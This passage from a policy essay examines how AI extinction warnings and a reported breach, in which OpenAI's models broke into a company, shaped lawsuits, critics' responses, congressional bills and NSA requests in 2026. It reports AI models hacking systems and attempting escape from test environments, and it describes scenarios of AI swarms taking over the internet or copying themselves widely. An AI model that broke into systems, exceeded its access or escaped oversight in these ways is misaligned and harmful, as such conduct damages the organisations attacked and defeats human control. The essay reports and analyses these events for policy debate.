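California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk harm on the catastrophic scale the laws define. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose that its models had broken into a company. Critics of extinction talk could cite this as a drawback of writing laws around catastrophe. But Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's act, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the breach and that the companies lobbied to weaken it.

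On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had violated the state's computer-access law. The suit treated the breach much as a prosecutor might treat hacking by a person. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, but said the risk from present models was low. Common Dreams reported support from others in the field, including Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind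 in June.

Four days later, Dario Amodei published the essay in which he worried that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. According to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026), Amodei based the scenario on the Hugging Face attack and proposed a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. Anthropic committed to the first part regardless of what its rivals did. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman then backed a slowdown.

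In 2023, skeptics complained that executives who signed the extinction statement kept building AI as if they didn't believe it. Amodei's commitment partly answered them, though it covered only one of three steps. His forecast about the swarm can be checked by September 2027, long before the signers' forecast can.

### The backlash

Two days after Amodei's essay, Natasha Lennard argued in *The Intercept* that, whatever executives really believe, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms their technology already causes. She was concerned with data centers, AI in classrooms and AI in war, not with whether people still listened to warnings about hackers. She found the timing suspicious because left and right were uniting against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of doom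 predictions, which doesn't fit well with the view that executives make such predictions to attract investors.

Ball's objection comes closer to the subject of misuse. He wanted urgent legislation on fraud, deepfakes that subvert democracy and AI-made sexual images of children, and thought "apocalyptic fantasies" were the wrong reason for it. He borrowed from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, the idea that extinction claims can hide such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. He believed Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and mainly criticized journalists for not asking how Hubinger arrived at his number. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the industry had for years set the terms of the debate, and that interviewers wrongly assumed that people who build AI must know best.

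This argument is about attention. Ball rejects extinction warnings completely and still takes fraud seriously, but he is a science writer with his own sources and doesn't need Anthropic to learn about deepfakes.

David Strom, a columnist for the conservative site Hot Air, made the harshest charge. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) accused the leading AI companies of trying to build a cartel that would control the market, become too big to fail, and so avoid financial collapse. He thought Democrats were helping because they wanted power over what AI tells people. In his view, frightened people accept controls they would normally refuse.

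Strom nevertheless calls AI dangerous. He lists fraud, hacking, deepfakes, cyberattacks and weapons development, and writes that a hostile country with a good model is reason enough to be very worried. He cites the summer's break-ins as evidence that machines told to hack can do it well. The extinction warnings did not stop him from taking misuse seriously, but they did harden him against regulation, because he suspected nearly everyone who called for it of having an interest in the result. His readers might therefore agree with a senator about the danger of AI-assisted hacking and still oppose a bill to address it.

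Andrew Sharp, a technology commentator, came closest to showing the loss of credibility that critics predict. In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), he answered Amodei's prediction by listing earlier alarms, including OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 and Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment. He wanted people to treat the leading AI developers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Some of his reassurances about rogue AI, such as that bioweapons are very hard to make and that banks keep offline backups, would also apply to human attackers, so a reader he persuaded might worry less about misuse too. But as with the critics' list after Mythos, most of the alarms he cited were not about extinction.

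Security professionals had a more practical grievance. They feared that loose claims about rogue AI would take time and attention away from security work. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne thought the hacks were serious and that companies should be strengthening their defenses. Instead, he saw "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments", he said in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026). Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disputed Coxon's claim that a model could copy itself to thousands of ordinary computers, because the most capable models need machines that are practically supercomputers. Neither of them doubted that AI helps hackers.

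Not everyone writing for that audience felt this way. The same trade site, CyberScoop, published an op-ed by Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, which asked for safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI.

In October Scott Alexander answered the accusation that the warnings were a corporate plot. Besides the survey of mostly academic researchers, he pointed to people who had risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Alexander also showed that the warnings are older than the companies. In 2013, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and he had no job in the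 technology industry.

This is a good reply to Strom, whose theory requires the fear to be a pretense. It doesn't answer Ball or Sharp, who already believed the speakers were sincere but wrong. A person who has feared disaster since 2013 may still overestimate the danger. Lennard had set aside what the executives believed, so proof of their sincerity would not change her argument either.

### Congress and the White House

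In June, before the breach, a bipartisan House draft proposed to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also address ordinary hacking by extending through 2035 the law that lets companies and the government share information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

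By mid-September Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but would still override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

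None of the three had become law, and one was only a discussion draft. Still, the proposals had become much stronger in six months. A regulator that could block models would be useful against misuse as well as escape.

Some senators explicitly asked for protection against both dangers. In a letter of 13 October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to set standards and have federal laboratories test models for hacking ability, biological and chemical threats, and attempts to escape from test environments. The September hearing was titled "Rogue AI" but also covered misuse. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators about a human attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI rapidly tried thousands of passwords but failed because the utility had changed its default ones. Gaudette also asked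 for better sharing of threat information.

Senators at the hearing disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Trump was more dismissive. On 21 September he ridiculed the worry that "AI is going to kill us" and compared it to complaints about climate change (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). He promised not to stifle growth and said the Justice Department would "rein things in" if necessary. Cairncross also warned against overregulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, accused the companies of asking for an exemption from liability and said they should not get one. His distrust of their motives led him to favor holding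 them responsible for what they build.

The administration did more than Trump's post implied. By then it had made a second, unpublished agreement with the leading companies on testing models before release. In December, a White House task force on superintelligence gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

### The request to stop work on codes

The clearest action on misuse that autumn concerned encryption, which protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

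VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

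OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House promoted the statement and another from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that praised cooperation with the companies.

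Officials were therefore still acting on these companies' warnings three months after September. This is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because the NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers and can check the mathematics itself. It may also have helped that two companies with a reputation for alarm told the public there was no emergency. But the companies had reason to be calm anyway, since rumors about broken codes had already shaken cryptocurrency markets.

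VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. Meanwhile, the president was publicly mocking the fear of dangerous models.

### Separating the breach from the warnings

Dates and stated reasons give some idea of which event influenced which decision.

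| Step | When | What people pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between AI companies and the government about encryption | Since the summer | The companies' unpublished findings |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced the week before Coxon resigned | Sanders later cited the insiders' warnings |
| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | The week Coxon resigned | The breach, Coxon and Hubinger |
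| Trump's defense of his hands-off policy | 21 September | Growth and the race with China |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI | 30 September | Mainly the breach |
| Cantwell and Rounds's letter | 13 October | The breach and similar escapes |

The September warnings can't have caused the first two steps, which came earlier. Congress also had at least one major bill before the breach could have had much influence. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act, one of December's three bills, had a bill number by 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure.

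Hawley's investigation is the best example of the warnings helping, because he used predictions of extinction to press a company about a break-in. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that the senator, a Republican, cited Coxon and Hubinger in his letter to Altman and asked what would happen if AI agents hacked banks or utilities. He might have investigated anyway, since he also complained that OpenAI's August report had left out important details.

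The breach also gave the warnings much of their force, so some of what they seemed to achieve in September was probably an effect of the breach. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei built his scenario on it. Ball noticed that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new and wondered why their posts made such an impact. Most likely, the public could picture the danger for the first time. In dial tests that summer, an account of the breach also moved conservatives who had not responded to the executives' fears.

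Trump's post is the best evidence that the extinction warnings did harm, but they probably didn't change his policy. In the post, he answered the people who feared extinction while defending a policy that also leaves rules against hacking mostly voluntary. The warnings gave him an easier target in September, but he didn't suggest that he doubted the danger from hackers. In May, he had already given America's lead over China as his reason for postponing an order that dealt almost entirely with misuse.
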